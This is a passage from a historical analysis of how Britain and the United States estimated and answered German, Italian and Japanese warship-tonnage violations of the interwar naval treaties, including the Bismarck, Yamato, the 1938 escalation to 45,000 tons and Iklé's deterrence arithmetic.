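To check a declared tonnage, a naval architect could start from the ship's dimensions. With lengths in feet, the calculation is

displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × fullness ÷ 35,

where fullness is the share of a rectangular box that the underwater hull fills, and 35 is the number of cubic feet in a ton of seawater. A distant observer could measure length fairly well from a photograph and beam somewhat less well. Draught was harder, because it changed with the fuel aboard, and fullness was an educated guess unless someone saw the hull out of the water.

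The *Bismarck* was about 792 feet long at the waterline and 118 feet wide. Germany declared a draught of 26 feet, but the true figure was about 28.5. The table gives the displacement a naval architect would calculate under different assumptions.

| Assumed fullness | Draught 26 feet | Draught 27 feet | Draught 28.5 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 34,700 | 36,000 | 38,000 |
| 52 per cent | 36,100 | 37,500 | 39,600 |
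| 55 per cent | 38,200 | 39,700 | 41,900 |
| 58 per cent | 40,300 | 41,800 | 44,100 |

At 55 per cent fullness, an error of one foot in draught changes the estimated displacement by about 1,500 tons, or 4 per cent of the treaty limit. A violation of 10 to 20 per cent is 3,500 to 7,000 tons, so an error in draught alone would have to be about two and a half to five feet to hide it. But an architect who put the draught a foot too low and the fullness at 52 per cent instead of 55 would underestimate the displacement by about 9 per cent. A ship 10 per cent over the limit would then look almost exactly legal, while one 20 per cent over would still look suspicious.

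The *Scharnhorst*'s draught can be estimated from its displacement. In November 1935 Germany reported a waterline length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a displacement of 26,000 tons, according to Warshipsresearch. At 55 per cent fullness, a ship of that size and weight should draw about 22.7 feet. At its true 31,300 tons it would draw about 27.3. An observer could put most of this difference of more than four and a half feet down to fuel, because the ship could carry some 5,000 tons of oil.

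Much larger changes were hard to miss. According to the Nuremberg transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Raeder's lawyer asked him whether foreign experts would realise on sight that a supposed 10,000-ton ship had become one of 26,000 tons, and Raeder answered "Yes, of course". Germany could hope to hide only the remaining 5,300 tons.

A ship's speed was only a weak check on its declared displacement. By a common rule of thumb, the engine power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed and the two-thirds power of its displacement. A ship 20 per cent heavier than declared would need about 13 per cent more engine power to go equally fast. With the same engines it would lose about 4 per cent of its speed, or a little over one knot for a 30-knot ship, and a dirty hull or rough water could easily cause the same loss.

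### The *Bismarck*

*I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (Maiolo, 1996), which takes its title from British suspicions about the *Bismarck*, covers the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939. An unsigned Weapons and Warfare account of these suspicions gives a fairly detailed sequence of events, though its judgements need some care.

Germany handed over the ship's particulars in July 1936. The Director of Naval Construction, the Admiralty's chief ship designer, noticed the unusual combination of broad beam and shallow draught and concluded that Germany meant the ship mainly for the Baltic, where it would face the Soviet navy. Some senior officers agreed. By early 1937, others in the Naval Intelligence Division argued that the figures were probably false. They thought the ship was heavier, deeper and more heavily armed than Germany had said, and probably built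 to raid in the open ocean.

Both groups were trying to explain why the hull, at its declared weight and dimensions, would have filled only about 50 per cent of the box formed by its length, beam and draught. If the declared figures were true, the Germans had accepted an unusually slender hull, and shallow water was a sensible guess at the reason. False figures would have left no unusual shape to explain. A naval architect needed the hull's fullness or true draught to decide between these explanations, and no British officer could measure either while the ship was on the slipway.

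The Baltic explanation also suited the hope of many in London that Germany was focused on the east. Wark (1983), in *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys*, places it among the myths of British naval intelligence in these years. But it was a reasonable mistake for an engineer, because German ships did have to use shallow river mouths, and a designer who trusts the declared weight will look for a purpose that fits it.

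Captain Thomas Troubridge, the naval attaché in Berlin, wrote in December 1936 that Germany would drop the naval agreement "when the time is ripe", but that "the time is not yet". The sentence with this forecast did not reach the Foreign Office. Weapons and Warfare suggests that the ambassador, Sir Eric Phipps, wanted Troubridge to keep to naval matters. The Director of Naval Intelligence and the commander of the Home Fleet did see the full passage. The forecast was about German policy and did not mention tonnage, so its loss probably did little to hide the false figures.

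The *Bismarck* was launched in February 1939. Troubridge later recalled that a British diplomat in Hamburg thought it was "drawing a good deal more than she should". Draught was the right measurement, but a newly launched hull sinks deeper as the yard adds armour, turrets and machinery, so an observer would have needed to know how much of that was already aboard. By then the information had also lost most of its value as a warning, since Hitler denounced the agreement that April.

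Weapons and Warfare attributes the sceptics' failure to prevail to appeasement and a British habit of playing fair. Appeasement is a plausible reason, since a finding of fraud would have embarrassed a government that had chosen to deal with Hitler, but the habit of playing fair is too vague to test. Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, argues that the Admiralty had more rational reasons for its naval diplomacy with Germany than earlier historians allowed. If so, officers may have recognised some cheating and still judged the agreement worth keeping. This is hard to distinguish from outside from a refusal to see the cheating, because either would leave records containing many doubts but no accusation.

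British officials believed until after the war that the German battleships weighed about as much as their own. After British ships sank the *Bismarck* in May 1941, a naval officer who had taken part in the chase reportedly said that it "looked to be" about 50,000 tons. A newspaper article from that September, kept at the National Library of New Zealand under the title *Bismarck's Tonnage*, dismissed the remark because nobody can gauge displacement exactly from a ship's appearance at sea. That is true, but the officer's estimate was close, since the *Bismarck* weighed about 50,900 tons fully loaded, including fuel.

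### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion of aviation fuel damaged its bow. This gave Britain something close to an on-site inspection. According to ship histories, the British found that the cruiser displaced well over 10,000 tons, and London made no formal protest.

The story is technically believable. A dry dock exposes the whole underwater hull, so a naval architect can measure its fullness. Before the dock is drained, he can also read the draught marks on the bow and stern to within an inch or so. The *Gorizia* was about 600 feet long and 68 wide, so each foot of draught represented roughly 800 tons. An extra 1,500 tons would have made the ship sit nearly two feet deeper.

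The main uncertainty would have been the load, since a Zara-class cruiser could carry more than 2,000 tons of oil. Water in the damaged bow would have added to the uncertainty. The dockyard could have reduced it by asking how much fuel was aboard, which it had an ordinary reason to know before docking a damaged ship.

But accounts of the story usually cite no dockyard report or measured weight, so it is unclear how far over the limit the British thought the ship was, or how sure they were. The broad finding is probably true, because it matches the weight later histories give for the class. If the British government did have this finding, it was the best-founded suspicion of the period, and it concerned a violation of limits still in force, since the Washington limits bound Italy until the end of that year.

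### The *Yamato*

The *Yamato* shows how long a determined government could hide a ship's size, although the ship broke no treaty. Japan hid the spending by listing imaginary destroyers in its naval budget, which American officers relied on to track Japanese shipbuilding. It called the 18.1-inch guns "special type 40 cm", which implied a calibre of about 16 inches. At Kure, where the *Yamato* was being built, the authorities fenced off the slipway and covered the harbour-side windows of passing trains. At Nagasaki, they hung curtains around its sister ship, the *Musashi*, and built a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

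The table follows the American estimates, which come from Pyke and a NavWeaps chronology. The true figures were about 63,000 tons and nine 18.1-inch guns.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement in tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Naval attaché, on Japanese designs | 45,000–55,000 | No estimate |
| January 1938 | Naval attaché | Considerably above 35,000 | 16-inch |
| October 1939 | Naval attaché | 40,000–43,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
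| October 1942 | ONI | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| Spring 1943 | Pacific Fleet intelligence | No estimate | Nine 17.7-inch |
| February 1944 | Photograph interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | 18-inch |
| August 1944 | ONI's weekly bulletin | 40,000 | 16-inch |
| December 1944 | ONI | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| April 1945 | Staff officers off Okinawa | No estimate | 18.1-inch |

The estimates did not improve steadily. The 1936 figure was closer than the one ONI used six years later, after the *Yamato* had joined the fleet. The 1938 estimate was more accurate than the personal opinion of its author, the attaché Captain Harold Bemis. He thought the new ships would not greatly exceed 35,000 tons, but other attachés in Tokyo disagreed, and he reported their view. The British, German and French attachés all said 45,000 tons, the Italian said 46,000 and perhaps 50,000, and the Soviet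 said barely more than 35,000.

In January 1939 the British assistant attaché returned from Nagasaki with an estimate that the *Musashi*'s hull was more than 720 feet long, based on welding lights he had seen through the screens around it. The ship was actually 839 feet long, or 1.165 times that figure. The weight of similarly shaped ships rises with the cube of their length, so an analyst who estimated 40,000 tons for a 720-foot ship should have estimated about 63,000 for an 839-foot one.

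In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin of *The New York Times*, who opposed building very large American battleships, sought a statement that Japan was not building any. The Japanese navy ministry would neither confirm nor deny it. On another occasion a Japanese spokesman denied that the navy was building ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", which was literally true because the ships under construction were larger.

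The most striking failure was that ONI kept discounting the *Yamato* class's 18-inch guns after the Americans had evidence of them. In February 1944 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the Japanese base at Truk, and one picture showed a *Yamato*-class ship in the corner. Interpreters correctly identified 18-inch guns. Ship designers worked out that a ship carrying them had to displace at least 60,000 tons, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical. That June, a prisoner who had been Admiral Yamamoto's clerk repeated Japanese sailors' jokes about the "special type" guns, which convinced Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer. ONI was still discounting the larger guns in its bulletin at the end of August.

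Malcolm Muir's *Rearming in a Vacuum* (1990) argued that this ignorance led the United States to design its battleships against "irrelevant benchmarks", such as expiring treaties and British ships it would never fight. Pyke accepts part of this, but the 1936 treaty still restricted American designers, and they mainly wanted ships fast enough to escort carriers. The treaty powers also raised their own limit on suspicion alone that Japan was building above 35,000 tons, though they would have needed the true figure to design a ship that could match the *Yamato*.

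### Cruisers, torpedoes and ships that did not exist

The Mogami-class cruisers misled American analysts partly because they were badly designed. On trials in 1935 the welded hull of the *Mogami* distorted and several fuel tanks split. Foreign observers who heard about this concluded that the ships were fragile light cruisers of about the declared 8,500 tons. In April 1940 the American attaché reported that the class now carried ten 8-inch guns, as its designers had always intended, and that someone had seen the new guns on two of the ships. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it thought the hulls could not bear the weight. This reasoning was sound for ships of the declared tonnage, but the declared figure was false.

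In 1941 a book by William Puleston, a former director of naval intelligence, still listed the class at 8,500 tons with 6-inch guns. The error became clear in June 1942, when American aircraft photographed the wrecked *Mikuma* after the Battle of Midway. The photographs were taken close enough for analysts to estimate its displacement accurately.

American officers followed the rebuilding of Japan's older battleships well but underestimated the resulting displacements by several thousand tons. They also did not notice that the Kongō class's speed had increased from 26 knots to 30.

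Some intelligence errors overstated what Japan was building. "Reliable" reports described Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with eight 11-inch guns, and a British informant at Yokosuka supplied a sketch. Japan had never designed such a ship. Pyke says that the United States ordered its six large Alaska-class cruisers in response, and that Japan then planned its own large cruisers to counter them. The two reports Pyke cites date from 1941, after the American order of September 1940, so if the link is right, the United States must have been responding to earlier rumours. A country that relies on suspicion may therefore respond to violations that never happened as well as miss real ones.

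The most dangerous intelligence failure probably involved torpedoes, which the treaties did not limit in size or range. Japan had used 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s, and from 1935 an oxygen-fuelled version that could run up to 40 kilometres. When American officers visited the Japanese navy's torpedo school in March 1937, they asked whether Japan was considering anything above 21 inches. Their hosts said that a larger torpedo would be too cumbersome for destroyers, then hurried them over to a 21-inch one. The visitors believed this, and ONI did not acknowledge the 24-inch torpedo until April 1943.

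### Why the estimates were wrong

Historians have offered several explanations for these failures, but none fits every case. Technical limits explain much of the uncertainty about weight, since two small misjudgements could produce an error of 9 per cent. They explain much less about the *Yamato*, which was 80 per cent over the old limit, or about the torpedoes.

Pyke blames American errors mostly on Japanese secrecy, especially after the war in China began in 1937. Assessments of Japanese aircraft support this, since they were accurate in the 1920s, when factories were open to visitors, and became much worse once Japan closed them to outsiders. But Pyke also finds that assessments of the Japanese navy were mediocre throughout, even when attachés could walk freely around Sasebo. They could count workshops and inspect propellers there, but their visits did not reveal how much a cruiser weighed.

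Earlier historians, including John Dower and David Kahn, held that racism distorted American judgement. Evidence of the racism is plentiful. One ONI assessment from around the time of the Washington conference called the Japanese "naturally unfitted for any mechanical pursuit". Later writers give more weight to mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one's own side does. In 1939 the attaché credited the *Yamato* with twelve 16-inch guns, the armament American designers were moving towards. Fletcher Pratt, a popular naval writer, thought it technically impossible to fit several 18-inch guns in a turret and expected Japan to copy the American 16-inch gun.

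Prejudice and mirror imaging probably did the most harm when someone had to decide whether to believe a good report, as with the Mogamis' new guns. But the *Bismarck* case suggests that contempt for the rival is not a general explanation. British officers did not have a low opinion of German engineering, yet they still settled on a displacement figure nearly 7,000 tons too low.

Political reluctance explains the British record better than the American one. Britain wanted to protect its naval agreement with Hitler, and apparently also kept quiet about the *Gorizia*. ONI underestimated the *Yamato* for years, even though it expected everyone to cheat and a larger Japanese threat would have helped the navy ask for money.

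Pyke finds that American officers' estimates of Japan's industrial and strategic position stayed highly accurate, while their estimates of its technology and tactics were flawed. They concluded that Japan could not win a long war against the United States. Industry was in some ways easier to assess, because a country cannot hide its dependence on imported raw materials, and an analyst can be wrong about one factory without being far wrong about the total. Reports on current warship construction were less reliable. In October 1939 the attaché reported eight new battleships under way when Japan had laid down two.

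Pyke argues that the accurate estimates mattered more, because the Americans planned to fight a war of attrition. A country with that plan, and the time to carry it out, could tolerate an undetected extra thousand tons in a rival's cruiser. The same information did little to protect an outpost such as the Philippines, which Japan could attack long before the American advantage in shipbuilding took effect.

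## Diplomatic and building records: how governments answered violations

Suspecting a rival of building oversized ships protected a country only if it acted on the suspicion. Britain answered Germany's violations of Versailles by legalising a German fleet, and apparently never protested to Italy. Japan got the firmest response, although the battleships that provoked it broke no treaty.

### Why detection may not deter

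The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that people designing nuclear agreements worried too much about catching violators and too little about what would happen after they were caught. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Those consequences could come from world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, or military measures that restored the old balance or went further.

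Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises the article in which Iklé developed the argument a year later. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought the injured government might also hold back if its long-term policies mattered more than "countering an accomplished evasion". A threat merely to restore the balance was a weak deterrent, since the cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé argued that to deter cheating, the other parties had to show that they would do more than catch up, even though this would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

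Some simple algebra shows why catching up is not enough. Let G be what the violator gains if it gets away with cheating, and p the chance that the victim both detects the violation and responds. If the response only restores the balance, the violator's expected gain is (1 − p)G, which is positive unless a response is certain. If the victim also imposes a cost C, the expected gain is (1 − p)G − pC, so cheating pays unless

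C > G(1 − p)/p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the violation but would respond to a detected violation only a quarter of the time. The chance of punishment, p, is then 20 per cent, and the violator's loss from punishment must be more than four times what it hoped to gain. Perfect detection would lower that multiple to three. If detection stayed at 80 per cent but the chance of a response doubled, the multiple would fall to one and a half.

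### The 1935 agreement with Germany

In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the arms limits of Versailles and told visiting British ministers that he wanted a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. His envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, opened talks in London on 4 June by refusing to discuss anything else until Britain accepted that figure. The cabinet accepted within days, and the two governments exchanged notes on 18 June.

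Britain's reasons were partly arithmetical, because the Admiralty had to plan for fighting Germany and Japan at the same time. On the Washington figures, Britain could match Japan by sending 315,000 of its 525,000 tons of capital ships to the Pacific. That would leave 210,000 tons at home against at most 183,750 for Germany. By the square law, the home fleet would have a 31 per cent advantage in fighting strength if the ships were equal, but only 9 per cent if each German ship were 20 per cent more effective. This calculation leaves out Italy, so a 35 per cent ratio was about as much as Britain could safely concede.

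The Admiralty did not expect German yards to reach 35 per cent before about 1942. It therefore gave up very little that it could have withheld, and in return it got a ceiling to plan against and a promise of information about German ships.

Another reason was the kind of navy Germany might build. The ratio applied class by class, except that Germany could have 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage and, in some circumstances, as much as Britain. Maiolo argues that the Admiralty hoped to steer Germany towards a conventional battle fleet, which the Royal Navy knew how to fight, and away from a fleet of fast raiders and submarines built to attack merchant ships. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises this account as saying that Hitler ignored the advice of his naval staff and so gave Britain an advantage. If that is right, even an overweight *Bismarck* was the sort of ship Britain preferred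 Germany to build.

One objection is that Britain rewarded a violator. Germany gained a legal right to submarines, which it had already begun building in secret, and France, which had helped to write the limits, had no say. In Iklé's terms, the violation left Germany better off, and detection does not deter a state that expects to gain from being caught. By 1938 the British government no longer needed to defend the change. When a member of parliament asked how Germany could join a naval arrangement given the Treaty of Versailles, Duff Cooper, the navy minister, answered that Britain had had a naval treaty with Germany "for some years" (Hansard, 1938).

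The objection would be stronger if Britain could have enforced the old limits. Enforcement would have meant threatening war within months of the violation, over a German fleet still far smaller than Britain's, and no major government proposed such a threat.

### Japan's withdrawal and the notes of February 1938

Japan followed the treaties' own procedure for leaving them. Early in 1934, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that Japan's foreign minister doubted whether limiting navies by ratios was rational (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that the Japanese navy, as an institution responsible for national security, was right to oppose limits that it believed endangered the country. Fatton blames the withdrawal on the government,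 which should have put diplomacy first but had never properly controlled the armed forces.

The other powers then tried to get Japan to accept at least the 14-inch limit on battleship guns. In January 1937 Britain prepared to tell Tokyo that all the other main naval powers had agreed to it, according to a telegram at the Office of the Historian. In *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1937), reported Japan's reply that it opposed any qualitative limit without a quantitative one.

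This refusal produced the quickest building response of the period. The US Navy had designed the battleship *North Carolina* for 14-inch guns but left room for 16-inch turrets, and it switched to the larger guns in the summer of 1937, before laying the keel. The ship kept armour designed to stop 14-inch shells. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for the *King George V* and could not switch without delaying the ship.

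There were also early hints about the size of Japan's ships. In December, Grew (1936) reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships of 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns.

Nearly fourteen months passed before anyone formally asked Japan about this. On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States each delivered a note in Tokyo. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told parliament the reason was "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized battleships and cruisers, according to Hansard. The British note, reproduced in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), asked for a reply by 20 February. If Japan did not reply, or did not provide the information and assurances requested, Britain would assume that it was building or had authorised ships beyond the limits.

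Japan refused on 12 February. In its reply, quoted in *Events Leading Up to World War II*, Japan argued that merely exchanging information about ships would not bring about fair disarmament without limits on total tonnage. It also saw no logic in taking its silence as evidence of oversized ships, according to the newspaper report *Details Refused*, and held the leading naval powers responsible for whatever followed.

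The Japanese had a point, since a government that only wanted to keep a modest programme secret might also have refused to answer. However, the *Yamato* had by then been under construction for three months. Without inspectors, the three powers had no better test, so they put the burden of proof on Japan and treated its refusal as evidence.

The notes also came after the most important American decision, President Roosevelt's request to Congress on 28 January to expand the armed forces. He made the request eight days before the notes and two weeks before Japan's refusal. The refusal helped to justify the expansion but cannot have prompted the request.

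### Raising the limit to 45,000 tons

The 1936 treaty allowed parties to exceed its limits in two ways. Article 25, the escalator clause, let a party depart from them if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Such a departure would lift the limit for the rest of the treaty's term. Article 26 let a party change its building programme for the current year if altered circumstances affected its security.

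American officials disagreed over which article to use. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the navy wanted to use Article 25 for every type of ship, without waiting for Britain. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the 1935–36 London conference, wanted to act with Britain and only for battleships. He also thought the United States could not certify, as Article 25 seemed to require, that Japan had built or authorised an illegal type.

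The State Department at first shared this doubt. On 8 March, Hull (1938) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship. A few days later he accepted Article 25 anyway. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull's draft explanation was that Japan's silence left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Suspicion was therefore enough to invoke the escalator clause, although its wording called for a known ship.

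Meanwhile, the Japanese ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office, apparently on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported the British terms on 1 March. Japan would have to declare that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build any ship outside the limits while the treaty lasted. It would also have to supply maximum tonnages and gun calibres and give warning of any change. Parliament would learn only that the assurances were satisfactory.

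The secrecy terms were generous, but Japan could not truthfully have accepted them. The British told the Americans privately that they at least "knew" the ambassador had reported the conversation to Tokyo. The quotation marks are in the telegram and may mean that codebreakers had read his report. According to the newspaper report *Bigger Ships*, London was still seeking a gesture from Tokyo at the end of May and had no indication of its intentions.

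France worried more about Germany than about Japan. Its representative told the March meeting that France could not establish whether Japan was building oversized ships, and warned of grave consequences if any other country built them. In April, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reported that the French feared an open-ended race among the continental navies. Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, thought even a high limit was better than none.

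That same month, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Size of Battleships* (1938), a newspaper belonging to Hermann Göring argued that Germany's treaty with Britain did not regulate the size of ships, so Germany could build 42,000-ton battleships if Britain began to. The claim about the treaty was false, since the 1937 agreement limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Germany was already building two battleships of roughly 42,000 tons.

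The United States had first refused to set any new ceiling. In May Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest ceiling the United States could accept, with guns still limited to 16 inches. When Britain pressed for less, Hull replied that the choice was 45,000 tons or no limit. The three powers signed a protocol on 30 June 1938, and Britain and Germany signed a matching one the same day. Britain announced it would keep its own new battleships to 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped other European navies would do the same.

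The response was restorative in Iklé's sense. It let the other powers build larger ships, as Japan was doing, but put Japan at no disadvantage unless they built them.

### American building, distance and Guam

Without assured retaliation, the main threat that could restrain Japan was that the United States would outbuild it. American industry could have done so, since it made about ten times as much steel as Japan's. But for most of the treaty period, Congress did not even pay for the ships the treaties allowed.

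Walsh's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944) cites a count of naval vessels that each power laid down and funded between the Washington conference and the start of 1929. Japan had 125 and the United States 11. The count exaggerates American neglect, because it gives a submarine the same weight as a cruiser and the United States still had a huge stock of wartime destroyers. Walsh also chaired the Senate's naval committee and had long campaigned for a larger navy. Still, other countries could reasonably have doubted that an American threat to outbuild them was serious.

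American building recovered in stages.

- In 1932 the Senate passed a bill to build up to the treaty limits, but the House took no action on it.
- In 1933 Roosevelt took $238 million from unemployment relief, which paid for 32 ships.
- In 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised a navy of full treaty strength. Most of the resulting ships replaced old ones.
- In May 1938 Congress went beyond treaty strength for the first time, increasing the authorised fleet by about 23 per cent.
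- In June and July 1940, as France fell, Congress authorised further increases of about 11 and then 70 per cent.

The 1938 act was the closest thing to an American punishment for Japan's refusal, and it met strong resistance. By Walsh's count, 28 senators and 100 members of the House voted against it. Opponents in the Senate wanted concrete evidence that anyone might attack the United States. Only the acts of 1940 clearly amounted to the double sacrifice Iklé had in mind, and they owed more to German victories in Europe than to anything Japan had built.

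Distance protected the United States, and Article XIX of the Washington treaty gave Japan similar protection by keeping American bases far away. Japan gave up this protection when it left the treaty. The New Zealand Herald editorial *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) argued that the ban on fortifications had been worth more to Japan than the freedom to build very large battleships. If so, the United States could have punished Japan's withdrawal quite cheaply by fortifying its islands in the western Pacific.

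The United States chose not to fortify Guam. Early in 1937 Roosevelt was considering a proposal to neutralise the Pacific islands instead, Hornbeck told the embassy in Tokyo (*The Chief of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs (Hornbeck)*). In December 1938 a board of officers under Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported that Guam was "practically defenseless" against any major power based nearby. The board thought a strong fleet base there would make the Philippines practically immune to a large attack.

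Admiral William Leahy, the navy's senior officer, roughly estimated that making Guam hard to capture would cost $80 million, less than the price of one large battleship. The navy asked for $5 million to improve the harbour. In February 1939 the House struck out even this, by 205 votes to 168, because opponents saw it as a first step towards fortification. Japan therefore kept most of the benefit of Article XIX after leaving the treaty.

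### How long the answers took

Two pairs of battleships show how the delays added up.

| | *Bismarck* and *King George V* | *Yamato* and *Iowa* |
|---|---|---|
| Rival laid the keel | 1 July 1936 | 4 November 1937 |
| First serious suspicion | Early 1937 | December 1936 |
| Formal response | None | Notes in February 1938, new limit in June 1938 |
| First close estimate of true size | After the war | February 1944 |
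| Opponent laid the keel of its own ship | 1 January 1937 | 27 June 1940 |
| Rival's ship entered service | 24 August 1940 | 16 December 1941 |
| Opponent's ship entered service | December 1940 | 22 February 1943 |
| Gap | Under 4 months | 14 months |

The British ship was ready so soon because Britain acted before it had evidence of a violation. According to Navy General Board, the government approved a schedule of ten new battleships in January 1936, half a year before Germany laid down the *Bismarck*. If Britain had started only in February 1939, when a diplomat in Hamburg thought the newly launched hull sat too deep, a ship built at the same pace would have been ready in January 1943, leaving the *Bismarck* without a new British opponent for 29 months.

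The *King George V* was lighter and less heavily armed than the *Bismarck* because Britain built early and had settled the design before anyone suspected the German ship. Britain responded to larger foreign ships with two 40,000-ton battleships with 16-inch guns, the *Lion* and *Temeraire*. It laid them down in the summer of 1939, stopped work when war came and never finished them.

In the Pacific, suspicion arose eleven months before Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel. The United States still started the *Iowa* 32 months after the *Yamato* and, though it built the ship about 18 months faster, finished about 14 months later. Diplomacy accounts for only a small part of the delay, since less than five months passed between the notes and the new limit. The navy laid the *Iowa*'s keel two years after that.

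Some of that time was unavoidable, because designers had to settle the details of a new and much larger ship and a yard had to make room for it. The political process added more time. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1938) lists seven steps between the Navy Department's recommendation of a ship and the president's approval. Even then, an act that authorised ships did not necessarily provide the money.

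If the navy had laid the *Iowa*'s keel as soon as the limit changed in June 1938, and built at the slower peacetime pace of the *North Carolina*, the ship would have been ready in December 1941, at almost the same time as the *Yamato*. It would still have been some 18,000 tons lighter, since nobody in Washington knew how large the *Yamato* was.

Two new American battleships, the *North Carolina* and *Washington*, entered service in the spring of 1941, before the *Yamato*. Like the *King George V*, they came from a replacement programme already under way before the notes of February 1938. A government that relied on building ships instead of retaliating had to start before it could prove the ships were needed.

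### Japan's window in 1941

The American programme of 1940 was large enough to defeat Japan, but hardly any of its ships could arrive before 1943. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941 to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. By the square law, assuming ships of equal quality, Japan's fighting strength would fall from 49 per cent of America's to 42, then 25, then 9. This decline gave a Japanese leader who thought war likely a strong reason to want it soon.

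When a country orders warships to deter a rival, the rival can learn from newspapers roughly when they will be finished, which gives it a deadline for attacking. The more ships the country orders at once, the faster the rival expects its relative strength to decline, and the stronger its case for striking first. A nuclear deterrent creates no such deadline because it is already in place.

How much the American building programme influenced Japan's decision to attack in 1941 is open to dispute. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, and the Japanese navy had enough in reserve for perhaps two years. That would have set a deadline even if Congress had ordered no ships. Japan was also already at war in China and wanted the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The building programme made waiting look worse, but it probably did not give Japan its reasons for war. Japan attacked nine days before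 the *Yamato* entered service, so its leaders evidently did not time the war around their largest ship.

The danger arose because the United States neglected naval building for years and then rushed to catch up. This does not mean it should have built less. If it had built steadily up to the treaty limits from 1930, more of its fleet would have been ready by 1941, and Japan would never have got so close to the 70 per cent it wanted.

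### Tolerance, ignorance or lack of will

Governments left most actual violations unanswered. This shows that they could safely ignore the violations only if they knew roughly how large the violations were and had judged them harmless. They did not know roughly how overweight Japan's cruisers were, so their inaction in that case does not show that they had decided to tolerate the excess.

The 1935 agreement is the best example of deliberate tolerance. Britain knew that Germany was breaking Versailles, had worked out how large a German fleet it could accept, and was about to build new battleships. The case of the *Bismarck* is less clear. Officers who suspected that the ship exceeded its limit did not know by how much, so they could not calculate whether the excess was safe. Navy General Board argues that Britain could not accuse Germany without solid evidence and had none.

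Britain's silence over the *Gorizia* looks more like a lack of will, if it is true that the dockyard at Gibraltar found the cruiser well over the limit. In 1936 Britain was in a bitter dispute with Italy over the invasion of Ethiopia and wanted Italy to sign the new naval treaty. An accusation would have made that harder and revealed that British officers had measured a foreign warship that had come in for repairs. The vote on Guam shows a lack of will more plainly, because the House had the Hepburn report and turned down even the harbour works.

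Lack of proof cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1938 the treaty powers acted against Japan on evidence that Hull found incomplete. They had less to lose by accusing Japan, which had already left the treaties. Accusing Germany or Italy would have endangered an agreement that Britain still had or hoped to get. The treaty made this worse because its escalator clause covered oversized ships only when a country outside the treaty built them. If a member built one, the others could adjust a single year's programme under Article 26, denounce the treaty or keep quiet.

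## The record of war: whether the excess tonnage changed outcomes

Britain and the United States did little about most of the overweight ships before the war, so these ships went into battle with their advantage intact. Their combat record is only a rough check on whether that advantage was militarily significant, because they fought in few battles and the outcome of each had many causes.

The table sorts the advantages that appeared in those battles by how each navy obtained them.

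| Advantage | How the navy obtained it | Where it came into play |
|---|---|---|
| The *Bismarck*'s extra weight | Broke a limit, or at least a duty to report honestly | Denmark Strait, May 1941 |
| Thick side armour on the Zara-class cruisers | Broke a limit | Matapan, March 1941 |
| The *Vittorio Veneto*'s mix of guns, armour and speed | Broke a limit | Matapan |
| Torpedo tubes added to the Myōkō-class cruisers | Broke a limit | Java Sea, February 1942 |
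| 8-inch guns on the Mogami-class cruisers | Lawful after the limits lapsed | Sunda Strait, March 1942 |
| The *Yamato*'s size and guns | Lawful after the limits lapsed | Off Okinawa, April 1945 |
| The Type 93 torpedo | Never limited | Java Sea, Savo Island |
| Night-fighting training | Never limited | Savo Island, August 1942 |
| Radar | Never limited | Matapan |
| Naval aircraft and their crews | Never limited, although the treaties capped carrier tonnage | The loss of the *Bismarck*, Matapan, Okinawa |

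### Denmark Strait and the end of the *Bismarck*

On 24 May 1941 the *Bismarck* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* met the British battlecruiser *Hood* and the new battleship *Prince of Wales* between Greenland and Iceland. Eight minutes after the first shots, a shell from the *Bismarck* set off the *Hood*'s magazines, and the ship broke in two and sank.

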